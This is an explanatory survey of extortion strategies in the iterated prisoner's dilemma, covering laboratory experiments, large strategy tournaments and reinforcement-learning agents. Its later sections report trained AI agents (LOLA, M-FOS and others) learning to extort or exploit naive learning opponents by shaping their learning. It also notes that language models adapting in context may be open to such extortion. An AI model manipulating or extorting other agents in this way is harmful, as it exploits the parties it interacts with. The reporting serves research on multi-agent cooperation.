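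Becks and Milinski inferred extortion strategies from the results, looking for extorters among players who had finished at least 10 percent ahead. They acknowledged that the behaviour did not strictly meet Press and Dyson's definition. The experiment is stronger evidence that a bonus makes people hold out for an unequal split than that people use exact extortion strategies.

Power over the partner can have a similar effect. In Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski's *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016), one player played separate games with two others. In one version, this player could replace a partner every ten rounds with someone who had been sitting out and earning nothing, so a partner couldn't discipline an extorter by refusing to cooperate. Of 29 players with this power, 13 behaved like extorters, and they earned 27.1 cents compared with 22.1 for the rest. Without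 the power to replace partners, only one player behaved that way.

People also attempt extortion without a bonus or special power. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* reports that these attempts succeeded only in games where extortion was part of an equilibrium. In the other games, attempted extortion destroyed cooperation.

### Is extortion partly prosocial?

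Milinski (2021) argued in *Extortion* that extortion is a prosocial, though greedy, strategy because it usually answers cooperation with cooperation and gives the partner a reason to cooperate. The claim is reasonable when extortion is compared with constant defection. A χ = 3 extorter and a partner who always cooperates together earn 5.64 points a round, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection.

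The case is weaker if the alternative is an ordinary human partner. In the experiment on replacing partners, extorters cooperated in 37 percent of rounds and their partners in 59 percent, an average of 48 percent, compared with 52 percent in groups without an extorter. An extorter and a partner together earned 43.2 cents, slightly less than the 44.2 cents in the other groups, but extortion moved about 6 cents away from the partner.

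Milinski also estimated that about 40 percent of people are potential extorters. That figure comes from experiments that gave people a bonus or unusual power. Extortion was rare without the power to replace partners, so the figure probably reflects those conditions more than how many people would extort in everyday life.

### How a higher demand can backfire

The students' refusals inspired the mathematical question of whether a fixed strategy could make extortion unprofitable. In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) identified several classes of strategies that do, which they called unbending strategies. Against these, an extorter who raises χ always lowers their own score.

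An extorter that demands a larger share from a generous ZD player ends up with a lower score. A generous player with a factor of 2 ensures that it falls short of 3 points by twice as much as its opponent does. This confines the two scores to a line that leads up to mutual cooperation, where each player gets 3. The extorter confines them to a second line, and the match settles where the two lines cross. Raising the extortion factor χ tilts the extorter's line and moves the crossing point further from mutual cooperation, so the extorter gets a larger share of a surplus that has shrunk by more than enough to cancel the gain.

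With a generous factor of g and Axelrod's payoffs, the extorter's score is

s_X = (3χg − 2χ − 1)/(χg − 1),

which falls as χ rises for any g above 1.

PSO Gambler, a memory-one strategy that a computer search optimised for tournaments, is also unbending. Its probabilities of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD are 1, 0.52, 0 and 0.12. The next table shows the extorter's score against three opponents, calculated with the formulas in the papers by Chen, Fu and their colleagues.

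| Extortion factor | Against AllC | Against a generous player (g = 2) | Against PSO Gambler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1.5 | 3.31 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.33 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 2.20 | 1.91 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 2.05 | 1.84 |

At χ = 2, PSO Gambler scores about 1.5 points a round to the extorter's 2.0. The extorter still wins the match and gains twice as much as its opponent over the mutual defection payoff, but it would have earned almost 3 points a round with χ close to 1, which splits the gains almost equally.

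Press and Dyson let the opponent adapt to a fixed extorter, whereas Chen and Fu fixed the opponent's strategy and let the extorter adapt. This leads the extorter to reduce its extortion factor χ towards 1, where it plays like tit-for-tat (TFT). Chen and Fu also let both players learn, and found that an unbending player could still bring about a fair split as long as it stayed partly unbending.

An unbending player lowers its own score by refusing to give in. Against a χ = 3 extorter, PSO Gambler scores 1.30 points a round, while AllC would score 1.91. Refusing can benefit the player only if the extorter is trying to raise its own score and can change its strategy. The programs in the laboratory couldn't change, and the students competing for a bonus had a reason not to. Chen and Fu add that a real player may struggle to recognise extortion in time, or may give up resisting too soon.

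Not every cooperative strategy is unbending. With Axelrod's payoffs, an extorter earns 2.25 points a round against WSLS at χ = 2 and 2.36 at χ = 3, so the extorter gains by demanding more. The result changes if taking turns exploiting each other earns players less than mutual defection (T + S < 2P). With T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −3, a χ = 2 extorter loses 0.45 points a round against WSLS, which loses 0.23. The extorter scores lower than WSLS here because the extortion relation multiplies losses as well as gains.

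Population size matters much less for unbending players than for extorters. In a well-mixed population containing only PSO Gambler and a χ = 2 extorter, selection favours PSO Gambler once there are at least three players.

### Unbending players on a grid

*Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) tested whether unbending players also hold back extorters when players meet only their neighbours. The researchers placed AllC, an extorter and PSO Gambler on a 10-by-10 grid, where each player had four neighbours. At each step, a random player died and a neighbour's offspring replaced it, with higher-scoring neighbours slightly more likely to reproduce. The offspring usually copied its parent's strategy but occasionally received a random one.

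At χ = 1, all three strategies cooperate with one another and earn the same, so each averages a third of the population. The paper's formulas for rare mutation and weak selection give these long-run shares:

| Extortion factor | AllC | Extorter | PSO Gambler | Extorter's share when only AllC is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| 2 | 37% | 23% | 39% | 40% |
| 4 | 36% | 25% | 39% | 44% |
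| Extremely large | 33% | 28% | 39% | 50% |

Extorters fall below a third of the population at every χ above 1. At χ = 4, a single extorter has a 0.7 percent chance of taking over a population of PSO Gamblers, while a single PSO Gambler has a 1.5 percent chance of taking over a population of extorters. A neutral newcomer would have a 1 percent chance. PSO Gambler does better than AllC against extorters because it gives up less to them. PSO Gambler and AllC do equally well against each other because both keep cooperating.

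On the grid, extorters stay below half of the population unless χ is extremely large, even without PSO Gambler. This is because they end up playing their own relatives, as in the earlier grid models. Adding PSO Gambler lowers their share further.

Unlike in a single match against an unbending player, extorters on the grid do better at χ = 4 than at χ = 2, because they gain more from AllC than they lose against PSO Gambler. An unbending strategy can therefore keep extorters in the minority without giving them a reason to demand less, as long as there are unconditional cooperators to exploit.

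The formulas apply only when scores have a small effect on reproduction. With stronger selection, the three strategies can coexist for so long that one almost never takes over, and the calculation no longer works.

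## 2017 to 2025: large tournaments and trained strategies

Researchers trained PSO Gambler, the strategy that held back extorters on the grid, to score well in a tournament with more than 170 entrants. An open-source library of strategies had made tournaments of that size practical, and extorters faced far more kinds of opponent in them than in the 19-strategy tournament of 2012.

### The Axelrod library

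Vincent Knight, a mathematician at Cardiff University, started the Axelrod library in 2015. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2016) explained in *An Open Framework for the Reproducible Study of the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* that researchers often tested a new strategy only against opponents they had picked themselves, and described it too vaguely for others to rebuild it. The library stores strategies as working code, with automatic tests that check each one behaves as described. It had 139 strategies in 2016, and Knight put the number at more than 250 in 2025.

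An extorter's score depends on how many of its opponents give in, so a researcher who picks only a handful of opponents may largely decide the result in advance. In a field of 200, the choice of any one opponent matters little. It also includes players with long memories, which most evolutionary simulations of extortion had left out. But the field isn't a random sample, because contributors write the strategies that interest them. The library has many variations on TFT and Grim but few players that always cooperate.

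### Training strategies to score well

Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, used the library to train and test strategies. They started with designs that can each represent many strategies, such as lookup tables, small neural networks and finite state machines, and used a computer to search for the best settings.

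The lookup table that came first in the tournament chooses each move based on the opponent's first two moves, the opponent's last two and the player's own last two. It has a response for each of the 64 possible combinations of these six moves. In effect, it contains four strategies of 16 entries each, and the opponent's first two moves determine which one applies for the rest of the match.

An evolutionary algorithm found the settings for most designs. By default, it kept the ten best of 40 candidates in each generation, mutated and recombined them to produce new ones, and ran for 500 generations. The researchers used particle swarm optimisation for PSO Gambler and similar strategies, which cooperate with set probabilities. In this method, candidates move towards the best settings found so far.

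The candidates earned their scores against the training opponents, so an extorter's poor results against its own copies would not have held it back, but the search did not produce extorters. Harper and colleagues thought this might be because several training opponents respond to one or two defections by defecting for the rest of the match. They also suggested that training for the winning margin might produce something closer to extortion. A companion study, *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, describes a memory-one strategy trained this way. It cooperated 95 percent of the time after mutual cooperation and never otherwise, so it was almost Grim rather than an extorter.

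### Rankings with and without errors

The tournament had 176 entrants and 200-round matches, and Harper and colleagues ran it 50,000 times. They also ran a version with 5 percent execution errors. These are some of the ranks by median score, with the average points per round in brackets:

| Strategy | No errors | 5% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 1 (2.96) | Below 15 |
| Hidden Markov model | 2 (2.95) | 6 (2.39) |
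| Finite state machine | 3 (2.95) | 10 (2.38) |
| Finite state machine trained with errors | 5 (2.92) | 3 (2.52) |
| PSO Gambler (memory-one version) | 10 (2.90) | Below 15 |
| Neural network trained with errors | 11 (2.86) | 2 (2.53) |
| DBS | 12 (2.86) | 1 (2.57) |

In the tournament without errors, trained strategies took the first eleven places. DBS, which was designed by hand to cope with errors, came twelfth, and it won the version with 5 percent errors. The lookup table did worse with errors because a defection in the previous two rounds could be an accident, a test or a retaliation, and the table cannot distinguish between them.

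Without errors, an extorter with χ = 4 typically won 151 of its 175 matches, more than all but three other entrants. None of the 15 highest scorers was among the 15 strategies with the most wins. With errors, the extorters dropped out of the top 15 for wins as well, partly because errors break ties. Grim, for example, typically won 156 matches with errors, many of which would otherwise have been draws between two cooperators.

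### Takeovers in populations of 2 to 14

The companion study put 164 of the library's strategies into Moran processes, two at a time, in populations of 2 to 14 players. The researchers measured how often a single newcomer took over from residents playing another strategy, and how often residents resisted a single newcomer. There were no errors or mutations. These are some of the average ranks:

| Strategy | Newcomer, N = 2 | Newcomer, N = 3 | Newcomer, N = 14 | Resident, N = 3 | Resident, N = 14 |
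|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Strategy | 1 | 1 | 23 | 1 | 1 |
| TF1 | 7 | 13 | 46 | 3 | 2 |
| χ = 4 extorter | 16 | 81 | 145 | 68 | 117 |
| AllD | 2 | 43 | 101 | 29 | 102 |
| ZDGTFT-2 | 112 | 92 | 70 | 95 | 68 |

The extorter did well only in populations of two, and even there AllD did better. In populations of six or more, the best newcomer was the finite state machine that Harper and colleagues had trained for high tournament scores. It took over populations of 14 about 21 percent of the time, three times the neutral rate of 7 percent. A newcomer at first plays mostly against other strategies, so, like a tournament entrant, it must score well against them.

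Resident strategies play mostly against their own copies, and the best ones could recognise those copies. Collective Strategy, a human-designed strategy, cooperates on the first move and defects on the second. After that, it cooperates only with an opponent that made the same two moves. When 13 players using it faced a single newcomer, the newcomer took over in less than 0.2 percent of cases.

Two other strategies, TF1 and TF2, acquired such a handshake through training, without anyone programming it. The researchers trained them to take over populations in which they started as half the players. TF1 learned to cooperate twice and defect once, then to cooperate from then on if its opponent had made the same moves. TF2 learned to cooperate once and defect twice when playing its own copies. In a 200-round match between two copies, each TF1 player loses 2 of a possible 600 points to the handshake,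 and each TF2 player loses 4.

TF1 has some protection against the mimics that Adami and Hintze expected, because it retaliates if its partner defects after the handshake. Errors could be a bigger problem, since one wrong move at the start can spoil the signal. TF3, trained with 1 percent errors, did not develop a handshake, although one case is not enough to conclude that errors were the reason.

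### Measuring extortion from a record of play

Extorters are defined exactly by four probabilities, but most strategies in the library have longer memories and don't fit the definition. In 2024, Knight and three colleagues published *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, which describes a way to measure how closely any player's moves resemble extortion.

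The method first estimates four probabilities from the record, by counting how often the player cooperated after each of the four outcomes. As in the proof without determinants, it then works out how each outcome changed the player's probability of cooperating. For an extorter, this change is always proportional to its own gain minus χ times its opponent's gain. The method finds the numbers α and β for which

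α × (own gain) + β × (opponent's gain)

comes closest to the four observed changes. It then squares the four remaining differences and adds them up. An exact extorter has a total of 0 and a value of χ = −β/α greater than 1. Applied to the true probabilities of some familiar strategies, the formula gives:

| Strategy | Squared distance | χ |
|---|---|---|
| Extort-2 | 0 | 2 |
| TFT | 0 | 1 |
| AllD | 0.06 | −2.9 |
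| PSO Gambler (memory-one version) | 0.07 | 16 |
| AllC | 1.24 | 0.06 |

A small distance is therefore weak evidence of extortion. TFT never outscores its opponent, AllD gives its opponent no reason to cooperate, and PSO Gambler never defects first. The match also has to be long enough to estimate a strategy's probabilities accurately. In a 20-round example, Extort-2's record gave cooperation probabilities of 1, 1/5, 3/8 and 0, when the true values were 8/9, 1/2, 1/3 and 0.

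Outcomes that never occur in a match also distort the distance, because the researchers filled these gaps with the player's overall rate of cooperation. If two TFT players cooperate throughout a match, their records look exactly like AllC's, and their distance is 1.24 instead of 0. TFT's distance averaged 0.77 in their large tournament, even though its rule never changes.

### Extorting only some opponents

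That tournament had 204 strategies:

| Strategy | Rank | Points per round | Matches won | Rounds of mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 1 | 2.94 | 23% | 9% |
| PSO Gambler (memory-one version) | 4 | 2.91 | 21% | 13% |
| ZDGTFT-2 | 31 | 2.72 | 0% | 8% |
| TFT | 69 | 2.64 | 0% | 16% |
| Extort-2 | 200 | 1.82 | 85% | 65% |
| χ = 4 extorter | 201 | 1.82 | 87% | 70% |
| χ = 3 extorter | 202 | 1.81 | 86% | 69% |
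| AllD | 203 | 1.81 | 93% | 80% |

Only a handful of the entrants were extorters, so they met one another too rarely for those matches to explain their scores. The main cause was that other opponents stopped cooperating. In rounds without mutual defection, the χ = 3 extorter averaged about 3.6 points, more than a player gets for mutual cooperation.

The highest-scoring strategies were far from extortion when playing against one another and closer to it against weaker strategies. Knight and his co-authors concluded that successful strategies extort weak opponents but cooperate with strong ones. The distances from extortion don't prove this on their own, because a match that ends in mutual defection also gives a small distance.

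The scores are firmer evidence that the lookup table exploited some opponents. It spent 9 percent of its rounds in mutual defection, so without exploiting anyone it could have averaged at most 2.82 points per round. It averaged 2.94, so it must often have defected while its opponent cooperated. An extorter's opponents would gain by cooperating more, but the scores don't show that the lookup table's opponents would have.

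Harper and colleagues found that the top strategies never defected first. Unlike an extorter, they would therefore not exploit AllC, the easiest victim because it always cooperates. They exploited opponents that defected first and then failed to defend themselves.

A memory-one strategy uses the same four probabilities against every opponent, and those of an extorter rule out lasting cooperation. No such strategy can therefore be an exact extorter against one opponent and a full cooperator with another. PSO Gambler, however, came fourth with a one-round memory and a cruder form of this behaviour. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation, but once it has exploited an opponent, it keeps defecting for as long as the opponent cooperates.

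The researchers also used the tournament scores to calculate how a very large population would evolve if it started with equal numbers of each strategy. Only high-ranking strategies survived, and the lookup table and the hidden Markov model ended with the largest shares. The calculation did not include mutation, so no new victims could appear.

### Thousands of randomly chosen fields

Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, drew about 11,400 random fields of between 3 and 195 strategies, rather than relying on a single list of entrants. Each field played four tournaments: one with neither errors nor random endings, one with errors, one with random endings and one with both. The main analysis is limited to error rates and ending probabilities of up to 10 percent.

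No strategy came first in all four tournament types. A strategy called Raider had the best median rank when matches had both errors and random endings, but it was not in the top 15 for any other type. The finite state machine trained with errors was the only strategy in the top 15 for all four types, and it was always in the top five. Training with errors seems to have made it better at handling unfamiliar conditions in general.

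No ZD strategies reached the top ranks. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that ZD strategies try to exploit everyone and cannot return to cooperation with strong opponents, because doing so takes a longer memory. That explanation fits extorters but not generous ZD strategies, whose weakness is that they do not exploit weak opponents. ZDGTFT-2 won no matches in the 204-strategy tournament, and a player that never outscores its opponent cannot average more than 3 points against anyone. The trained strategies could earn more than that from weak opponents to make up for bad matches.

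Strategies that played more like the ZD family tended to rank higher, and Glynatsi and colleagues took this as a sign that some extortion is beneficial. But TFT belongs to that family and AllC is far from it, so the pattern may only mean that reciprocity helps. They also describe ZD strategies as good at invading but poor at resisting invasion. The Moran study does not support the claim that extorters invade well. In populations of 14, the χ = 4 extorter ranked 145th of 164 as a newcomer, lower than it did as a resident.

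### Axelrod's second tournament again

Knight and colleagues recovered the original code for the 63 programs, including the random one, and ran the tournament 25,000 times to find out how much TFT's second victory depended on its opponents. TFT won 63 percent of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen, third in Axelrod's ranking, won 31 percent. It plays much like TFT but can escape from alternating retaliation, and every 25 moves it checks whether its opponent seems random or hostile.

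The researchers then added up to four of the library's other strategies, in every combination. TFT still won between 61 and 85 percent of these tournaments, depending on how many they added. After TFT's first victory, many entrants had designed their programs to cooperate with something like it. Knight concluded that the field particularly suited TFT and that generalising from it is a mistake.

When all 209 library strategies joined the original 63, TFT fell out of the top 16. The lookup table came first, and trained strategies took 11 of the top 16 places. The trained strategies had not faced most of Axelrod's programs in training, so this is some evidence that they can handle new opponents. But more than three quarters of the field came from the library they had trained on.

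Borufsen's program came 16th, the best result for any of the originals. The best original program came fifth with 1 percent errors and third with 5 percent. Some programs could recover from retaliation, which was of little use in Axelrod's error-free and mostly cooperative field but helped once mistakes were common.

First place therefore depends heavily on who enters. ZDGTFT-2 won in 2012 and again when the 2012 entrants were combined with Axelrod's, but came 31st of 204 in the larger tournament. The extorters' position was much more stable, with Extort-2 coming 18th of 19 in 2012 and 200th of 204 in the larger tournament. If the χ = 3 extorter had still averaged 3.6 points in rounds without mutual defection, it would have had to reduce mutual defection from 69 to about 25 percent of its rounds to match the winner. Far more of its opponents would have had to give in to extortion for that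 to happen.

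## 2018 to 2026: AI agents that learn to extort other learners

The strategies in the Axelrod library had finished training before they entered a tournament. When an agent learns while it plays, its opponent can influence what it learns. Training an agent to influence its opponent's learning is called opponent shaping. Agents trained this way against ordinary learners have learned to extort them, and two such agents can end up cooperating with each other if the training meets certain conditions.

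Most of the experiments below use the donation game with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1. Scores are in points per round above mutual defection, so mutual cooperation earns each player 1. An extorter with factor χ earns 3χ/(2χ + 1) against AllC, which is always less than 1.5.

### The learner as a climbing opponent

In reinforcement learning, an agent plays, receives a score and adjusts its parameters to raise that score. A common method, policy gradient, estimates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the expected score, then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that raises it most. If the parameters determine the probabilities of a memory-one strategy, the agent is the climbing opponent that Press and Dyson described. Researchers call such an agent a naive learner because it treats the other player as a fixed part of its surroundings.

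A naive learner that faces a fixed extorter therefore has a reason to cooperate, but two naive learners usually learn to defect against each other. An untrained agent cooperates roughly at random, and defection earns the most against a random player. Once both agents defect, neither can gain by cooperating a little more. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained 50 pairs of naive learners, which ended with an average of only 0.02 points.

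### Looking one step ahead

The same paper, which appeared at a conference in 2018, introduced the first opponent-shaping method, learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA). Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two agents' parameters, and V₁ and V₂ their expected scores. A naive learner changes θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent changes θ₁ to raise

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂.

Here Δθ₂ is a naive opponent's next step, and η sets its size. The step depends on θ₁ because the first agent's strategy determines which changes raise the second agent's score. The opponent moves towards defection if the first agent always defects, and towards cooperation if the first agent rewards it. LOLA, unlike naive learning, accounts for the increase in V₁ that this shift towards cooperation brings.

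Two LOLA agents averaged 0.94 points and mostly learned to play tit-for-tat, though nobody had programmed them to. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the result surprised the researchers.

In a separate comparison, a LOLA agent scored 0.72 points against a naive learner's 0.46. Switching from naive learning to LOLA raised an agent's score from 0.01 to 0.72 against a naive learner, and from 0.46 to 0.96 against a LOLA agent. An agent that anticipated a LOLA opponent's update scored no higher than one that simply used LOLA. But Foerster and colleagues had tested only gradient-based methods, which improve a strategy in small steps, and they suspected that a wider search might find a way to exploit LOLA.

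*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) points out that LOLA also has practical limits. LOLA assumes a particular learning rule for the opponent, depends on estimates that vary widely from sample to sample, and accounts for only the immediate effect on the opponent's learning.

### Planning over a hundred updates

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, addressed these limits with a method called M-FOS, which works on two timescales:

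1. The agents play a repeated game, and the opponent then updates its strategy by its usual learning rule.
2. M-FOS receives both players' latest strategies and chooses its own strategy for the next game.
3. After 100 such games, training adjusts the rule by which M-FOS chooses strategies, so as to raise its total score over all 100.

M-FOS needs no model of how its opponent learns. It can also accept a low score in one game if this makes the opponent more cooperative many updates later. As in the Red King effect, the side that learns more slowly gains the advantage, but in M-FOS only the rule for choosing strategies changes slowly, and the strategy itself can change after every game.

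Lu and colleagues trained several kinds of learner against one another:

| Learner | Its score against a naive learner | The naive learner's score | Score when two copies meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| LOLA | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| M-FOS | 1.49 | −0.14 | 0.99 |

The naive learner did worse against M-FOS than it would have done by always defecting. An exact extorter can't achieve this, because pushing its opponent's score below the mutual-defection payoff would push its own even lower. M-FOS played TFT until the learner was cooperating, then alternated between an extortion-like strategy and defection. The learner adjusted in small steps, always to a strategy that M-FOS was about to abandon.

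A better test of extortion pitted M-FOS against an opponent that saw each of its new strategies in advance and calculated a near-perfect reply. M-FOS averaged 1.29 points against this opponent, and the two players' scores lay close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS. An extorter with χ = 3 would also earn 1.29 from AllC in this game. Lu and colleagues believed that M-FOS was the first learning algorithm to discover ZD extortion.

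M-FOS also exploited LOLA, earning 1.27 points to LOLA's −0.09, but only when trained with a genetic algorithm, which tries many random variations and keeps the best. When trained with a gradient-based method, M-FOS earned 0.97 and LOLA 0.98, which is almost full cooperation. The researchers reported the better result of the two methods for each pairing. The exploitation confirmed Foerster and colleagues' suspicion that a wider search could find a weakness in LOLA.

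Two M-FOS agents usually ended up playing something like tit-for-tat. However, Lu and colleagues trained them against naive opponents first and only gradually replaced those opponents with other M-FOS agents, because training two M-FOS agents together from the start is unstable and depends heavily on their initial strategies.

### Why two learning extorters can end up cooperating

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, explained why the schedule helped. They first studied memory-one strategies, whose scores they could calculate exactly.

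Shapers that trained only against naive learners learned to extort them, even when the shapers started as unconditional defectors. To check that this was extortion, Meulemans and colleagues fitted the formulas for extortion strategies to the probabilities learned in 64 runs. The fit was close, though not exact, and much better than for random strategies. The researchers then trained two of these extorters against each other, and both became cooperative.

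Hilbe and colleagues found that two extorters hold each other to a surplus of zero, but their extorters have fixed strategies. Extorters that learn can escape this outcome by much the same route as a population of extorters with small mutations. Each rewards the other for cooperating occasionally after mutual defection, and each responds to that reward.

Training in a pool of only shapers ended in mutual defection. None of them faced an opponent that learned over a series of games, so they never learned that rewarding cooperation could change an opponent's later behaviour. When the pool also included naive learners, the shapers learned to cooperate with one another.

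Against naive learners, a shaper that always defects can do better by sometimes cooperating after it has exploited a cooperator, because this gives the naive learner a reason to cooperate again. This moves the shaper from AllD towards extortion, and training against other shapers then moves it towards cooperation. TFT isn't stable in this pool either. Shapers that started with TFT moved to strategies that taught naive learners to cooperate faster, but these shapers still cooperated fully with each other.

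### When mutual extortion fails

Two LOLA agents can both learn extortion and get stuck playing it. Meulemans and colleagues varied the number of future learning steps that LOLA assumed its opponent would take. With only a few steps, LOLA's model of its opponent stayed close to the real one, which was also shaping LOLA's learning, and the two agents cooperated.

With 20 steps, the imagined opponent had moved far from the real one. Each agent was learning to extort an opponent that didn't exist, and both earned little. One of the resulting strategies still extorted a new naive learner, so the agents had not simply become unconditional defectors. Cooperation improved when Meulemans and colleagues added an ordinary learning term, which made each agent respond to the other's actual strategy. Two extorters therefore move towards cooperation only if each can also be shaped by the other.

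The failure was much worse in the game of chicken, which Lu and colleagues also tested. In this game, two players who both refuse to swerve lose 100 points each. LOLA agents learned to go straight to force the other player to swerve. This worked against most learners, but when two LOLA agents played each other, they averaged about −86 points.

### The same result with neural networks

Meulemans and colleagues then trained neural networks that could remember a whole series of 20 games, each 10 rounds long. A naive learner updated its strategy after every game, using a batch of 16 games played in parallel, while a shaper updated only after the whole series. Three quarters of a shaper's opponents were naive, and the shaper had to work out each opponent's kind from how it played.

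The shapers extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other. They first shaped the naive learners into defecting less, then exploited them near the end of the series. When the researchers removed the naive learners from the pool, the shapers no longer cooperated.

The same kind of network ended in mutual defection when trained with the M-FOS rule instead. A naive learner averages over 16 games, so a single move has only a small effect on its next update. The M-FOS rule gave this effect too little weight compared with the score in the current game. The new rule, COALA-PG, corrected this weighting.

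COALA-PG also worked in a small grid game in which two agents collect apples that grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river. Shapers got naive learners to do more than their share of the cleaning. The naive learners still earned more than they did alongside agents trained by the other methods.

### Adapting within a single match

These experiments needed two kinds of agent, one that learned quickly and one that learned slowly. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) showed in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that one network can fill both roles. A network that receives the full history of a match can change how it plays during the match while its parameters stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. Training changes the parameters much more slowly, over many matches.

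The agents played 100-round matches. Half of each agent's opponents were other learning agents, and half were memory-one strategies whose probabilities were drawn at random. The agents received no label identifying an opponent's type.

Weis and colleagues used two training methods. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is a standard form of reinforcement learning. Their own method, predictive policy improvement (PPI), trains a network to predict how a match will continue, uses it to simulate the next 15 rounds, and makes moves with higher predicted scores more likely. The network first learned from 200,000 matches between random memory-one strategies.

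To find out how cooperation arose, they also trained agents against other sets of opponents:

| Opponents during training | PPI | A2C |
|---|---|---|
| Random strategies only | Learns to find the best reply during a match | Same |
| A frozen copy of that adaptive agent | Extorts it, earning about 0.9 | Exploits it, earning about 1.25 |
| Another agent that has learned to extort | Both become cooperative | Both move towards cooperation, but some runs return to defection |
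| Random strategies and learning agents | Cooperation | Cooperation |
| The same mixture, with opponents labelled | Mutual defection | Mutual defection |
| Learning agents only | Mutual defection | Mutual defection |

The first three rows show the steps separately. An agent that faces varied opponents benefits from working out which one it is playing and adapting. An agent that always looks for the best reply will cooperate with an extorter, so a second agent can learn to extort it. When two agents that can learn to extort train against each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation, both during a match and through weight updates.

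The two comparison runs at the bottom of the table support this explanation. An agent that knows its opponent's identity from the start has no need to adapt during the match, so the other agent has no adaptation to shape. Agents that never meet random strategies also have no reason to learn to adapt. In the PPI version of this last run, the researchers changed a second thing by replacing the initial matches with random sequences of moves. The A2C version had no such initial training to replace, and its agents also ended in mutual defection.

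The evidence for the middle steps is less clear. The PPI extorter scored 0.9 points, more than its opponent but less than the 1 point it would have earned from mutual cooperation. The A2C agent scored more than that, but its play was irregular, and Weis and colleagues thought it might have found a more complicated way to exploit its particular opponent. The two agents played different frozen opponents, so their scores don't show which method is better at extortion.

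The matches also had a fixed length, which in theory removes the reason to cooperate. Weis and colleagues argued that 100 rounds were enough for their small networks to behave as if the match had no end. A larger network might learn to defect in the final round, which could weaken cooperation.

### What happens when the two sides are unequal

If only one side can keep learning, the last step towards cooperation is missing. The frozen agent in the second row of the table could adapt during a match, but its weights could not change, so it never learned to extort in return and its opponent had no reason to offer better terms. Weis and colleagues see their results as a promising route to cooperation between large AI models, which also adapt in context. But the frozen agent's result suggests that a language model that adapts to its opponent after training has ended might be open to the same kind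 of extortion.

An agent can gain more if it knows exactly how its opponent learns. In *Strategizing against Q-learners*, Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin (2024) studied opponents that use Q-learning, a common method in which an agent keeps a running estimate of the value of each action. They treated these estimates as the state of a game that a strategic player can steer, and measured how much that player could gain by knowing the algorithm.

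A better training method doesn't always lead to exploitation. When Meulemans and colleagues trained a COALA-PG agent with an M-FOS agent, and each also met naive learners, both agents earned about 0.85 points. M-FOS agents had defected when they trained only with each other and naive learners, so the agent with the stronger method helped the other cooperate. Both agents updated on the same slow timescale. Meulemans and colleagues expected a COALA-PG agent to extort LOLA, which learns as quickly as a naive learner, but they did not test this because they considered the comparison unfair. These cases suggest that differences in learning speed may matter more than differences in skill.

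It's also unclear how varied the training opponents need to be. Weis and colleagues filled half their pool with fixed opponents drawn from the whole range of memory-one strategies. Training agents mainly against copies of themselves would be closer to the runs that ended in defection.

### Aligning the other player's incentives

A single agent can also encourage cooperation without extorting its opponent or needing the opponent to cooperate during training. In *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games*, McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues (2025) trained an agent they called an enforcer. Its goal is a chosen linear relation between the two players' scores, such as equality, rather than a high score.

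The enforcer learns a strategy together with a second function, ψ (psi), which assigns a number to each of its moves. In a long match, it enforces equal scores if, in every round,

own score − opponent's score = ψ(this move) − expected ψ(next move).

As in the proof without determinants, nearly all the terms on the right cancel over a match, so the total difference between the scores stays small. For example, for TFT with Axelrod's payoffs, let ψ be 5 for defection and 0 for cooperation. If TFT defects against a cooperator, it gains 5 points on its opponent and cooperates next, so both sides equal 5. If it cooperates with a defector, both sides equal −5, and in the other two cases both are 0.

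Training reduces the mismatch between the two sides of the equation after every round. McAvoy and colleagues had an enforcer play 100 random opponents in succession, for an average of 100 rounds each. By the end, every possible pair of scores against it lay close to a line running from the mutual defection payoffs to the mutual cooperation payoffs. The enforcer had in effect learned TFT. An opponent that raises its own score against such an agent also raises the agent's score, and it does best by cooperating.

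The method also works when the game changes from round to round. In one test, each round of the prisoner's dilemma was followed by rounds in which neither player's actions affected the scores. The enforcer played against a policy-gradient learner, and across 100 runs both players' scores rose on average. Some learners made little progress even though the enforcer had made cooperation in their interest, because they failed to find the policy changes that would have raised their scores.

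The enforcer gives up pursuing its own score directly and must keep to its strategy while the opponent learns. The study covers games between two players in equivalent positions, where equal scores are a reasonable stand-in for fairness. McAvoy and colleagues chose fair and generous targets partly because two extorters end up defecting against each other. But the theorem also covers unequal relations between scores, so a developer could use the same method to train an extorter wherever the game allows one.

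## 2025 to 2026: language models in tournaments, and what follows for multi-agent AI

The agents in the last section learned to play through many training matches, but a large language model can enter a tournament without that training. It reads the rules and the history of the match, then writes its next move. The four studies below recorded how models treat cooperators and defectors, though none measured extortion. In two of them, the more successful players multiplied.

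### Seven tournaments with models from three companies

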